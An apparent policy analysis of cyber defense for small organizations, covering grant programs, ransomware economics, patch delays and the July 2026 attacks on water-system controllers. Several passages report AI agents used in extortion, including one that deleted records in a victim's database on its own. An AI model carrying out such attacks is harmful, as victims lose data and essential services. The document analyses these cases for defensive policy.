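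State and local associations have asked for $300 million for one year. In November, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still urging Congress to renew the program, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). Representative Bennie Thompson, who is expected to chair the House Homeland Security Committee from January, told Starks that extending it would be a priority. If states divided 80% of the $300 million evenly among the country's local governments, of which there are about 90,000 counting school and water districts, each would get less than $2,700. Spending on shared services, or on a small number of the weakest towns, would achieve more.

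The design also kept out some of the communities that most needed the money. Tisdale, who helped create the program at the White House, told Congress that it "excludes by design." Applying is easier for a town with a professional grant writer, and a town has to spend money before it is reimbursed. For a $100,000 project with a 40% match, a rural utility might have to find the full $100,000 and then wait for the government to reimburse $60,000. She recommended reserving 10% of the money for rural water, simplifying applications, and ending the pay-first rule for systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people.

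### Technicians, clinics and volunteers

Four smaller efforts send people or money to individual organizations. New York's is a state program, and the traveling technicians are still a proposal.

| Effort | Money | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| New York's water grants, announced 2025 | $2.5 million | At most 50 security assessments at $50,000 each, or 25 upgrades at $100,000 each |
| Traveling technicians for rural water (Tisdale's proposal) | $25 million a year for five years | About 45,500 systems serve fewer than 10,000 people |
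| University clinics | $20 million from Google in 2023 | 20 clinics |
| DEF CON Franklin, launched 2024 | Mostly donated time | Five utilities in four states in its first year |

In university clinics, students supervised by their teachers help nonprofits, towns and small utilities with security. The work also trains future specialists, but each group of students leaves after a term or two, and the next group has to learn the client's network again. DEF CON Franklin recruits volunteers from the DEF CON hacker convention to help water utilities with basic jobs such as changing default passwords and listing their equipment.

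None of these figures measures whether organizations suffered fewer attacks. The closest to a measured result is a Cyber Readiness Institute study of water utilities, which Cleaveland (2026) describes in *Project Kaleidoscope*. Utilities that worked with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security program as those that worked alone. Finishing a program does not prove that a utility is safer, and Cleaveland has a stake in the question because she chairs the association of university clinics. But the result supports her claim that free tools are not enough for people who have no time to learn them. According to Tisdale, most rural water systems have a single operator who runs the plant, does the driving, reads the meters and handles the phone calls.

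Company-funded access programs give water system operators credits and some training, but a traveling technician does the work beside them. That is why the Agriculture Department has used these technicians, known as "circuit riders", for ordinary water problems for about 50 years.

### Whether subsidies reward neglect

Critics of subsidies worry that a town that neglected its security will receive a grant while a neighbor that raised taxes to pay for protection gets nothing. Other towns may then wait for help instead of spending their own money.

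The three-town example shows when this is likely. Under the total-effort rule, suppose the government buys one unit of protection. The large town still wants three units in total, so it cuts its own purchase from three to two, and taxpayers have spent $50,000 without making anyone safer. Under the weakest-link rule, the grant to the small town makes all three towns buy more. The objection is therefore strong only against grants to organizations that would have paid for protection anyway.

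Actual programs probably fund some projects that depend on public money and some that don't. Officials from three states stressed to the GAO that renewing the grant program was important, but officials from other states planned to continue their projects with state, local or other federal money, so some of those projects might have gone ahead without the grants.

A matching requirement is supposed to screen out such cases by making applicants risk their own money, but it also screens out towns that have no money to put up. Lowering the match for the poorest applicants and keeping it for large cities would largely solve both problems. New York proposed mandatory security rules alongside its grants, so that a water system could not just wait for a subsidy. The proposed rules for drinking water cover systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Nationally, more than 81% of community water systems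 are smaller than that, and help for them would have to work without the threat of a penalty.

### Whether grants buy tools that nobody runs

A town can use a grant to buy monitoring software and still have nobody to read the alerts. When the grant ends, the town may be unable to renew the license. State officials told the GAO that it was hard to sustain projects after the program ended. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) listed unreliable funding and limited resources in smaller jurisdictions among the main worries of state technology chiefs.

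Two kinds of spending avoid much of this problem. One is a one-time expense that needs little attention afterward, such as replacing an old controller or setting up two-factor login. The other is a service that somebody else runs. Several American states, including Arizona, Texas and Oregon, have regional operations centers that support public bodies for free. Their staff can watch many towns at once, but there is a limit to how many.

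Britain has gone further in providing protection that requires almost no work from the people it protects. The NCSC offers public bodies a free service that stops their computers from connecting to known malicious sites. It also gets fake government websites taken offline, which protects even people who have never heard of the NCSC. In 2017, the first year of that work, the typical time such a site stayed up fell from 42 hours to 10, by the NCSC's own count. That figure doesn't show how much less money people lost, but it is better evidence than the number of licenses bought.

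The British government could offer every public body a service that blocks malicious websites, but blocking does not fix a hospital's old servers. Britain rations the help that takes people's time. One scheme gave small charities and legal aid firms about 20 hours with an expert to meet the Cyber Essentials standard, and the government had to choose who would get it.

### Whether volunteers can reach enough organizations

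About 350 people signed up for DEF CON Franklin in its first year, and the project worked with five utilities, or one in every 10,000 American community water systems. It therefore had enough willing hackers, but the work also requires a utility to trust a stranger with its control systems, someone to match the two and supervise, and an operator who is free that day. Adding volunteers without paying for coordinators would not meet these requirements.

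Volunteers can still help organizations they never visit. If five pilot projects produce a good checklist for a common pump controller, every utility that owns one can use it. Volunteers can also help in an emergency. Maryland, Ohio and Wisconsin have civilian cyber corps, and Cleaveland says that groups in a wider volunteer network have deployed thousands of people. Volunteers are less suited to returning every few months to check that an operator has not reconnected its pump controls to the internet.

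Paid technicians could do that, but at $150,000 a year each, including travel, $25 million a year would pay for only about 167 of them. Each would be responsible for more than 270 small systems, with less than one working day a year per system. One day is enough to find an exposed control panel and change a default password. Quarterly full-day visits would require roughly 800 technicians and about $120 million a year, less than half of what the state and local associations are asking Congress to spend on grants.

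## Will cheaper attacks reach targets that criminals used to ignore?

A rural water system that gets one day of expert help a year depends largely on nobody trying to attack it. Many small firms are in the same position, and most get through the year unharmed. AI models that can carry out attacks could change that by making attacks cheap enough to try on almost anyone.

### Why weak organizations escape attack

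*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), a Microsoft technical report, argues that so many badly defended targets come to no harm because attacking them would be unprofitable. A criminal who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average, including the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

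An attack is worth making when p × V > C, where p is the chance of payment, V is the amount paid and C is the cost of the attempt. The table applies this to two firms, with invented numbers.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack ends in a payment | 5% | 1% |
| Payment | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Average income per attack | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Average profit if an attack costs $3,000 | −$2,000 | $17,000 |
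| Average profit if an attack costs $100 | $900 | $19,900 |

When an attack costs $3,000, a criminal targets only the large firm, even though an attack on the small firm is five times as likely to succeed. If the cost falls to $100, the criminal targets both. Cheaper attacks therefore make the most difference to firms that previously had too little money to be worth attacking.

Criminals' choice of targets depends on time as well as cost. Even at $100 per attack, the large firm brings in about 22 times as much profit as the small one, so a gang that can manage only ten attacks a month would aim all ten at large firms. Small firms are in danger once gangs can run more attacks than they have large targets for, or once new criminals arrive who cannot break into larger ones.

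A weak firm may also escape attack because criminals don't know it is weak. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 small firms would pay $20,000 each after an attack and the rest would pay nothing. If each attempt costs $500, attacking all of them costs $500,000 and brings in $400,000, so the criminal would lose money. But if a model can identify the 20 by checking every firm at $20 each, the criminal spends $20,000 on checking and $10,000 on attacks, and collects the same $400,000. A model could therefore put weak organizations at risk by finding them, even if it is no better at breaking in.

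### Murphy and Stone's argument

Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled labor has limited the number of attacks, since there have always been plenty of vulnerable companies. They point to research on the Conti ransomware gang, which had open positions with demanding requirements and would probably have attacked more organizations if it had filled them. Trailing-edge organizations benefited from this shortage without spending anything. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end the shortage in several ways.

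Attacks will need less human work, which is the most direct reason to expect criminals to reach targets they used to ignore. People used to choose the target, move through its network and decide what was worth stealing. If an AI agent does most of this, a gang can attack many victims at once. This matters most when a batch of stolen passwords or a flaw in a popular product exposes thousands of organizations on the same day.

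More people will also be able to attack. Criminals once needed a basic knowledge of computing, and many people with that knowledge could earn a good living legally. Beginners can now use a model for guidance. They may be a particular danger to small firms, because an average profit of $900 means more to a beginner than to a gang that collects millions.

Murphy and Stone expect investigators to have more trouble identifying attackers, too. Investigators look for reused malware, familiar habits and working hours that match a time zone, and an AI agent may leave fewer of these clues. A criminal who is less afraid of arrest will accept a smaller profit. This part of the argument is less certain than the rest, because Murphy and Stone also expect defenders to develop new methods of attribution eventually, and a criminal still has to collect the money, which also leaves evidence.

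Finally, attackers will exploit published flaws faster. While building a benchmark, one of the pair exploited several serious flaws within hours with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far less capable than today's.

Murphy and Stone agree that AI can also help defenders by keeping track of a company's machines and noticing suspicious traffic, but somebody has to fit these tools to each company's network, and trailing-edge companies lack the staff. They also argue that a company that waited until attacks became common before spending the money would be hiring at the same time as everybody else. Equifax, the American credit agency, had two years to fix weaknesses it knew about before its 2017 breach and did not finish.

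### Why low investment favors the attacker

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of offense-defense scaling, rising investment helps attackers first and defenders later. The model also helps explain why the same technology can make one company safer and another less safe. Suppose a company's software has 100 flaws, and an attacker and the defender search it independently. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not found and fixed.

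| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds and fixes | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 90 | 10 | 81 |

The two searches mostly find different flaws in the first row, but mostly the same ones by the third. A leading-edge company can hope to move from the first row to the third, with a bad period in between, while a trailing-edge company that changes nothing moves from the first row to the last.

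The model doesn't account for harmless flaws, attacks that need several flaws together, or the flaws that new software keeps adding. It also leaves out stolen passwords and employees deceived by callers, neither of which a patch can fix.

### Who the victims are

Ransomware gangs were attacking small organizations long before they had AI agents. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, found that about 96% of ransomware victims of known size had fewer than 1,000 employees. Nearly all organizations are that small, so this figure doesn't show that gangs prefer small targets. In the United States, well under 1% of firms with employees have 1,000 or more. If firms that large make up 4% of victims, a large firm is at least four times as likely as a smaller one to be a victim.

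A limit of 1,000 employees also puts a five-person workshop in the same group as a manufacturer with 900 staff. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, gives a finer breakdown in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In its cases from the second quarter of 2026, 35% of victims had 101 to 1,000 employees and 18% had 11 to 100. Only 5% had ten or fewer, according to Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). The median victim had 750 employees, 50% more than in the previous quarter.

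A move toward small victims would have produced a decrease instead of that increase. However, Coveware warns that its cases are not a representative sample, and a firm with eight employees is unlikely to hire an extortion specialist like Coveware. Coveware also considers the number of employees a weak predictor of risk, though it is a better predictor of the kind of attack. Large companies more often face attackers who target them specifically and trick their staff, while smaller ones tend to suffer break-ins through unpatched software or compromised remote access.

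Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) had already described this division. The Akira gang was attacking many mid-sized companies at low cost. It generally demanded less than gangs that targeted big companies, but a higher-than-average share of its victims paid. Criminals were therefore making money from cheap, high-volume attacks before AI agents could run them.

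Research on hospitals gives some support to the idea that the smallest targets escaped attack. Critical Access Hospitals were underrepresented among the attacked hospitals that Neprash and colleagues studied. Gangs may have found these small hospitals less rewarding, but attacks on them may also have been less likely to be recorded in the researchers' database.

Firms with 300 employees have been normal targets for years, so the organizations that criminals used to ignore are probably much smaller than Verizon's limit suggests. It is still unclear whether cheaper attacks will reach a clinic with 12 employees or a water system with a single operator.

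### What victims pay

Lower costs matter less to criminals if victims stop paying. Most sources agree that fewer victims now pay, but their estimates of the share vary widely. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put it at 28.8% in 2025, down from 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered an attack. Of those whose data was encrypted, 48% paid, about the same as in earlier years. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) gives the survey's median payment as $769,000.

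| Source | Cases | Share that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Incidents from many contributors, 2025 | 31% | $139,875 |
| Chainalysis | Cryptocurrency payments, 2025 | 28.8% | $59,565 |
| Coveware by Veeam | Its own cases, second quarter of 2026 | 19% | $150,000 |
| Sophos | Survey of mid-sized organizations, early 2026 | 48% of those with encrypted data | $769,000 |

Much of the variation in payment rates comes from which victims each source counts. Sophos leaves out firms with fewer than 100 employees, while Chainalysis can detect a small payment from a victim who never sought help. The sudden 35-point drop in Chainalysis's rate is hard to find in other data. In Verizon's data, the share of victims that paid fell by only four points between 2024 and 2025, so the true decline was probably much smaller than Chainalysis's figure.

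Total ransom payments have fallen less than the share of victims who pay. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the year before, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments.

News reports drew opposite conclusions about small firms from Chainalysis's work. The Record reported that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025 as more gangs focused on larger victims. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) reported that attackers were turning to small and medium-sized firms because large ones increasingly refused to pay. Both reports could be right if they describe different gangs. The median covers only victims who paid, so it would also rise if gangs attacked more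 small firms and most of those firms refused.

Coveware's figures show that payments track victim size poorly. In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment fell by half while the median victim size grew by half. The average payment rose 176% to $1.88 million, largely because one group extorted high-profile law firms.

Attackers can also buy access to a network from criminals who specialize in breaking in. According to Invezz, Chainalysis found that the price of access fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If attacking the small firm in the example is worth $1,000, buying access to it would have lost money at the 2023 price but could make money at the 2026 price. AI may not be the reason for the drop, since a glut of stolen passwords would also lower the price.

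Towns may be more attractive targets than their budgets suggest. In Sophos' survey, 72% of state and local governments paid the ransom, the highest share of any sector. Smaller organizations were also less able to stop attacks before encryption or extortion. Those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34%, compared with 46% for those with more than 3,000.

### Why victim counts mislead

Many counts of ransomware victims come from leak sites, where gangs name organizations and threaten to publish their data. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) recorded 6,256 victims named on these sites in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. The sites leave out many victims who pay quickly, so a change in who pays can look like a change in whom gangs attack.

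Suppose a gang attacks 100 small firms and 100 large ones each year. In the first year, 60 small firms and 20 large ones pay before the gang names them, so its leak site lists 40 small firms and 80 large ones. If only 20 small firms pay in the second year, the site lists 80 small firms. That is twice as many as the year before, although the gang attacked the same number.

Verizon warns that gangs also repost old victims, copy each other's lists and invent attacks to seem more successful. It compared the lists with known payments and found that, for the median gang, about 9% of the listed victims had paid. That is far below the 31% in Verizon's incident data, partly because victims who pay quickly are missing from the lists and perhaps partly because some of the listed attacks never happened.

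Falling payment rates probably do not explain the whole increase in named victims. Verizon found that the share of victims that refused to pay rose from 65% to 69%. Even if gangs named every victim that refused, the rise in refusals would have lengthened their lists by about 6%, while the number of claimed victims rose 50% in 2025. The rest of the increase must come from more real attacks, false claims or both.

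Small victims are the most likely to be missing from every source. A shop that restores its files from a backup, or closes, may tell neither the police nor an insurer. Even a legal duty to report may not cover it. Since May 2025, Australia has required organizations to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. The rule covers only victims that pay, and it exempts organizations with a turnover below A$3 million unless they operate critical infrastructure.

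### Extortion with the help of AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a case from August 2025 in which a criminal used the company's coding agent to do much of the work of stealing data and extorting its owners. The attacks hit at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker obtained medical and financial records and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said one person could now do what might once have taken a team, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

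The victims included religious institutions and emergency services, which a gang seeking a multimillion-dollar ransom would not target first. This fits the prediction that cheaper labor leads criminals to attack a wider range of targets. But the lowest demand was nearly four times the $20,000 that the small firm in the example would pay, so the case is stronger evidence that one person can attack many mid-sized organizations than that criminals have begun attacking the smallest ones.

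In July 2026, researchers described JadePuffer, their name for an extortion attack that an AI agent had carried out. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) reports that the agent encrypted or deleted records in a working database without human intervention. But CyberScoop reports that the agent used a password that had not come from the victim's systems, so a person had probably obtained it earlier. The researchers had seen no other victims. One of them, quoted in ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, said the cost to an attacker who runs such an agent on a stolen account is "close to zero."

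JadePuffer is a single case and provides little evidence about which organizations will be attacked next. Its outcome is still a warning for small victims, because an agent may delete records permanently, and an organization without good backups would then lose its data even if it paid the ransom.

Other criminals use AI after they have stolen the data. Arete (2026), a firm that responds to attacks, observed that gangs appeared to be using it to find the most valuable items in stolen files. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes FulcrumSec, an extortion group that uses AI to gain leverage over its victims. This could matter a great deal for small firms, because few criminals would take a week to read the files of a 12-person law office, but a model can search them for the one document the office would pay to keep private.

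Most AI-assisted attacks so far rely on familiar techniques. Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI mostly added to established methods in the first half of the year, and Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved rare techniques. This is much more reassuring for a well-defended bank than for a trailing-edge organization, which old techniques can still defeat and which was safe mainly because attackers had to spend time using them.

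### What still limits criminals

Cheap attacks can still make little money. WannaCry spread by itself, so each new victim cost the attackers almost nothing. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' Bitcoin address, according to Murphy and Stone. WannaCry is an imperfect example because American prosecutors blamed North Korea, whose motive remains unclear. But a criminal who infects thousands of small firms still has to persuade them to pay, answer their questions and convert the payments into money they can spend.

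If we add the cost of collecting one payment, K, to the earlier formula, an attack is worth making when p × (V − K) > C. For the small firm, with a 5% chance of a $20,000 payment and a cost of $100 per attack, K would have to exceed $18,000 to make the attack unprofitable. The criminal pays collection costs only for the few attacks that succeed, so these costs protect small victims only if they use up nearly the whole ransom. They matter more if the criminal spends a long time negotiating with victims who end up refusing to pay.

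Negotiation probably still limits how many small victims a gang can handle, but a language model can negotiate too. Laundering looks like a weaker limit. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The ransom payments that Chainalysis had traced for that year totaled about 5% of that amount.

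Police pressure has had mixed effects. The Record reported that raids on several large gangs scattered their members into smaller operations, some of which use malware so poorly made that victims can recover their files without paying. Attackers working alone or in very small groups accounted for 13% of Coveware's cases in the first quarter of 2026 and 17% in the second. These attackers may be easier to resist, but they may also be more willing to attack a small clinic, because doing so usually doesn't provoke the government response that shutting down a fuel pipeline does.

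Victims have also learned that they may get nothing for paying. When police raided the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. This distrust is probably one reason why, in the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything.

However, refusing to pay may not protect small firms once attacks are cheap enough. Suppose a criminal attacks 100 small firms at $100 each, breaks into 20 of them and receives $20,000 from each of five. If refusal becomes so common that only one firm pays, the criminal still receives twice what the attacks cost. All 20 firms still have stolen data or stopped computers, and the patients or residents who depend on them are no better off.

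### What would show a shift toward small victims

The most useful figure would be the yearly risk of an attack for organizations of each size. Small firms' share of all victims is a poor substitute. Suppose a country has 100,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones, and the number of small firms attacked each year rises from 100 to 300 while the number of large firms attacked rises from 20 to 30. The risk to a small firm has tripled, while the risk to a large one has risen by half. But small firms' share of victims has only risen from 83% to 91%, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

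If Murphy and Stone are right, the risk should rise fastest among organizations with fewer than 100 employees. Chainalysis should see many more payments of a few thousand dollars, and the number of these payments would be more informative than the median payment. Criminals who sell access to networks should find buyers for access to small firms that they could not sell before. If the risk instead rose equally for organizations of all sizes, that would suggest a general increase in crime.

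Random surveys are the best way to reach victims who never asked for help. The British government's survey includes businesses with fewer than ten employees, and its next edition could compare ransomware rates by business size before and after Mythos Preview. Ransomware is so rare among very small firms that the survey may need a larger sample to detect even a doubling. Australia could learn more by lowering its turnover limit and asking about attacks that did not end in a payment.

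Verizon's next report will be an early test if it follows its usual schedule and covers November 2025 to October 2026. Only about half of that period comes after the April announcement of Mythos Preview. The report would also have to divide organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees into smaller groups to be of much use on this question.

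## Do fixes reach organizations that struggle to patch?

Criminals can attack a small organization more easily if it leaves known weaknesses open for months. Some of these weaknesses are software flaws with a patch that nobody has installed. Others are misconfigurations, such as a factory password that nobody changed or a pump controller that anyone can reach from the internet, which have no patch because they are not flaws in the code. In July 2026, attackers disrupted American water systems through misconfigurations like these, which software makers could not have removed by finding more flaws.

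### The path from discovery to installation

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker. The table shows the steps that follow and what commonly delays each one.

| Step | Who has to act | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the report | The finder and the maker | More reports than people to read them |
| Writing and releasing the patch | The maker | Volunteers with little time; products the maker no longer supports |
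| Adding it to other products | Device manufacturers | Testing and certification |
| Learning that it exists | The user | No list of machines; nobody assigned to read notices |
| Installing it | The user or an outside provider | Equipment that cannot stop; dependence on a vendor |

Volunteer projects tend to fall behind on handling vulnerability reports, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports shows. At small firms, the delay is mostly in installation. Patches for the common software they use arrive promptly, but the firms may have nobody responsible for installing them. A hospital may know about a patch for a scanner but have to wait until the manufacturer approves it and the ward can spare the machine.

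Towns have many separate systems to update. Bonnie Keeler, director of the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, pointed out in the center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* that each well, tank and pump has its own computer system and sensors. The small industrial computers that open valves and dose chemicals "can't be updated on demand," Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The manufacturer has to certify the fix, the plant may have to stop, and sometimes no fix exists.

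AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Suppose a flaw takes 10 days to check and 30 to patch. A device manufacturer then needs 60 days to add the patch to its product, and a hospital needs another 90 to install it, for a total of 190 days. If AI cuts the first two steps from 40 days to four, the hospital gets the fix 36 days sooner. But attackers can study the patch as soon as it is released, and the hospital is still exposed for 150 days after that.

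### How quickly attackers and defenders move

The vulnerability data company VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities whose first known exploitation was in 2025. Attackers had begun exploiting about 29% of them on or before the day the flaw became public. Even a firm that installed every patch within 14 days would have been exposed to those flaws at first. Prompt patching still helps, because the first attacks on a new flaw often hit a few chosen targets, and most firms have some time before attackers reach them.

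Many organizations take longer than two weeks to patch. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in edge devices, which connect a network to the internet and include firewalls and remote-access equipment. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

The British government's survey is more useful for comparing organizations by size. Large firms were more than twice as likely as businesses overall to have a policy of patching within 14 days, though actual patching is probably slower than the policies require.

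### WannaCry and Equifax

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped WannaCry, and the malware began spreading 59 days later. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organization was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. The NHS's digital agency had told hospitals to patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The auditors also found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched organizations.

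Equifax had far more money than a small hospital, but it lacked what Nather calls capability and failed in a similar way. The maintainers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, released a patch on March 7, 2017. Equifax's security team told staff to install it within 48 hours, but the company did not have a complete list of where it used Struts, and its scans missed a vulnerable system. Attackers broke in 67 days after the patch came out and took data on about 147 million people.

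### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

On July 26 and 27, 2026, a coordinated attack affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's IT agency told Fortune (2026) that investigators had confirmed malicious activity in each system's technology, but that not every town had necessarily lost service. Michigan identified nine affected systems. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, and the count later rose to at least 12.

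In August, CISA gave a national figure for July, describing malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" (quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported this as more than 100 utilities. One utility can have several exposed systems, and an attacker can target a system without getting in, so attackers may have broken into far fewer utilities.

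The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) names two series made by Rockwell Automation, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. After reaching a controller over the internet, the attackers changed its network address so the utility's computers could no longer find it, and set a new password to lock out the operators. At least one organization also found changes to the program its controllers run.

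Many of the exposed controllers were connected directly to cellular modems, which let operators check remote pumps without driving to them. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of these connections had no firewall or gateway. CISA's July 30 alert (2026) warned that operators, vendors or installers may have added modems without recording them, and that routine scans may miss them. It advised even utilities with mature security to check for them, because attackers were targeting water organizations "of all sizes."

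The effects depended on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could operate the equipment by hand. The table draws mainly on *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026) by LevelBlue, a company that sells managed security.

| Place | What stopped working | How service continued |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Controls for the well and treatment plant | Water stored in the town's tower |
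| Plymouth, Minnesota | Communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations | Staff ran equipment by hand |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Automated controls | Staff used backup procedures |
| Nine systems in Michigan | Not published | All kept operating safely |

Elsewhere the effects were more serious. The FBI received reports of flooding and of lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. In its alert, CISA mentioned boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. According to SecureWorld, the agency later said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which may be fair for the country as a whole but less so for towns told to boil their water.

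Repair could be quick where a town had a backup and staff who could restore it. Braham's public works staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to its mayor's statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Plymouth had its communications working again by Tuesday afternoon, two days after the attacks began. A utility without its own backup might have to wait for the contractor that installed the controller. Owners of a MicroLogix 1400 also needed Rockwell's instructions to get back into a device with an unknown password.

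None of this repair work required a patch. CISA told utilities to take controllers off the open internet, turn on password protection, change default passwords and accept connections only from known computers. The FBI and EPA also recommended turning the key switch on each controller to the position that blocks program changes. An operator can turn the switch without buying anything, if somebody can physically reach the controller.

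### Attribution and the use of AI

By late August, no American agency had formally attributed the July attacks. Intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was responsible but were still debating which group within it had carried out the attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). President Trump had said publicly that he did not think Iran was to blame, and one official suggested that agencies might be reluctant to contradict him.

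In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and five other agencies attributed an earlier campaign against controllers, active since at least March, to a group affiliated with Iran. At one victim, the attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The methods resemble those used in late July, but LevelBlue points out that the Rockwell controller models are different. The same group may have moved on to new models, or someone else may have copied its approach.

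Sources also disagree about whether anyone claimed responsibility. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that the CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guards, claimed the attack, but McLaughlin reported on August 12 that they had not. A claim would prove little, because such groups often exaggerate. In late November, the security company Palo Alto Networks published research on servers the CyberAv3ngers had used against industrial controllers. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) lists one server that also appears in the federal advisory. This connects the group to the earlier campaign but does not establish who attacked Minnesota.

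Nobody has publicly established that the July attackers used AI. CISA's alert and the FBI and EPA notice do not mention it. Security vendors told SecureWorld that AI helps attackers find exposed machines and write exploits, but they offered no findings about this case. The attackers might have used AI without leaving evidence, but they had no need for an advanced model. Public search engines such as Shodan list devices reachable from the internet, and Rockwell's customers use ordinary software to program its controllers.

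According to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, attackers used commercial AI tools in January 2026 after breaking into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The security company Dragos found that Claude had identified a system connected to industrial equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers seemed to know little about such equipment. They never reached the controls. AI may therefore do more to help attackers understand a plant than to help them find a way in.

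If Iran was responsible for the July attacks, the economics of ransomware also don't explain them, because a government trying to frighten people can attack a town that would never pay a ransom. Chris Harris of the Arkansas Rural Water Association told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people in a town of 300 can't see why Iran would care about them and don't realize that attackers are "attacking whatever they can."

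### The factory password at Aliquippa

A similar attack had already happened in Pennsylvania on November 25, 2023, when attackers reached a controller at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa and displayed an anti-Israel message on it. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* notes reports that they also shut down a pump on a drinking water supply line. The controller, made by the Israeli company Unitronics, was open to the internet and still had its default password, according to TechRadar. The wider campaign compromised at least 75 devices.

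CISA's main advice in 2026 was the same as in 2023. Utilities had two years and eight months between Aliquippa and the July attacks to act on it, including 110 days after the federal advisory of April 7, 2026. Equifax and the NHS had about two months to install their patches. The extra time did not help utilities that never received the warning or did not know they owned a modem. WaterISAC, the water sector's warning service, has about 400 members, fewer than one for every 100 community water systems. After the July attacks, Harris's association urged its members to take exposed devices offline, but he did not know how many had.

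### What the water attacks mean for each policy

The case for giving software makers the best AI models first is weakest here. LevelBlue found no public evidence that the July attackers relied on a specific software flaw. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* connects a known flaw to the earlier Iranian campaign, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used it to get into Minnesota's systems. Even if Rockwell had used the best model available to remove every flaw from its controllers, an attacker could still have gotten into a controller that had no password. End-of-life devices no longer get patches at all. Manufacturers still matter, because they choose how a device behaves when a customer first plugs it in.

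The attacks give programs that help the weakest defenders directly a reason to send technicians before AI credits. A model that searches code for flaws will not find a modem in a locked cabinet beside a water tower, though it could help a technician interpret a network scan or write a plan for replacing old equipment.

The attacks offer little support to either side of the argument about releasing models. Withholding a model capable of offense would not have stopped an attacker who didn't need one, and a town with nobody to run the model would not have benefited from a wider release. Delaying release could still prevent a worse attack if a future attacker needed a model's help to change a plant's operation without anyone noticing. But these attacks came 110 days after the April advisory, so it isn't safe to assume that defenders will use the time a delay gives them.

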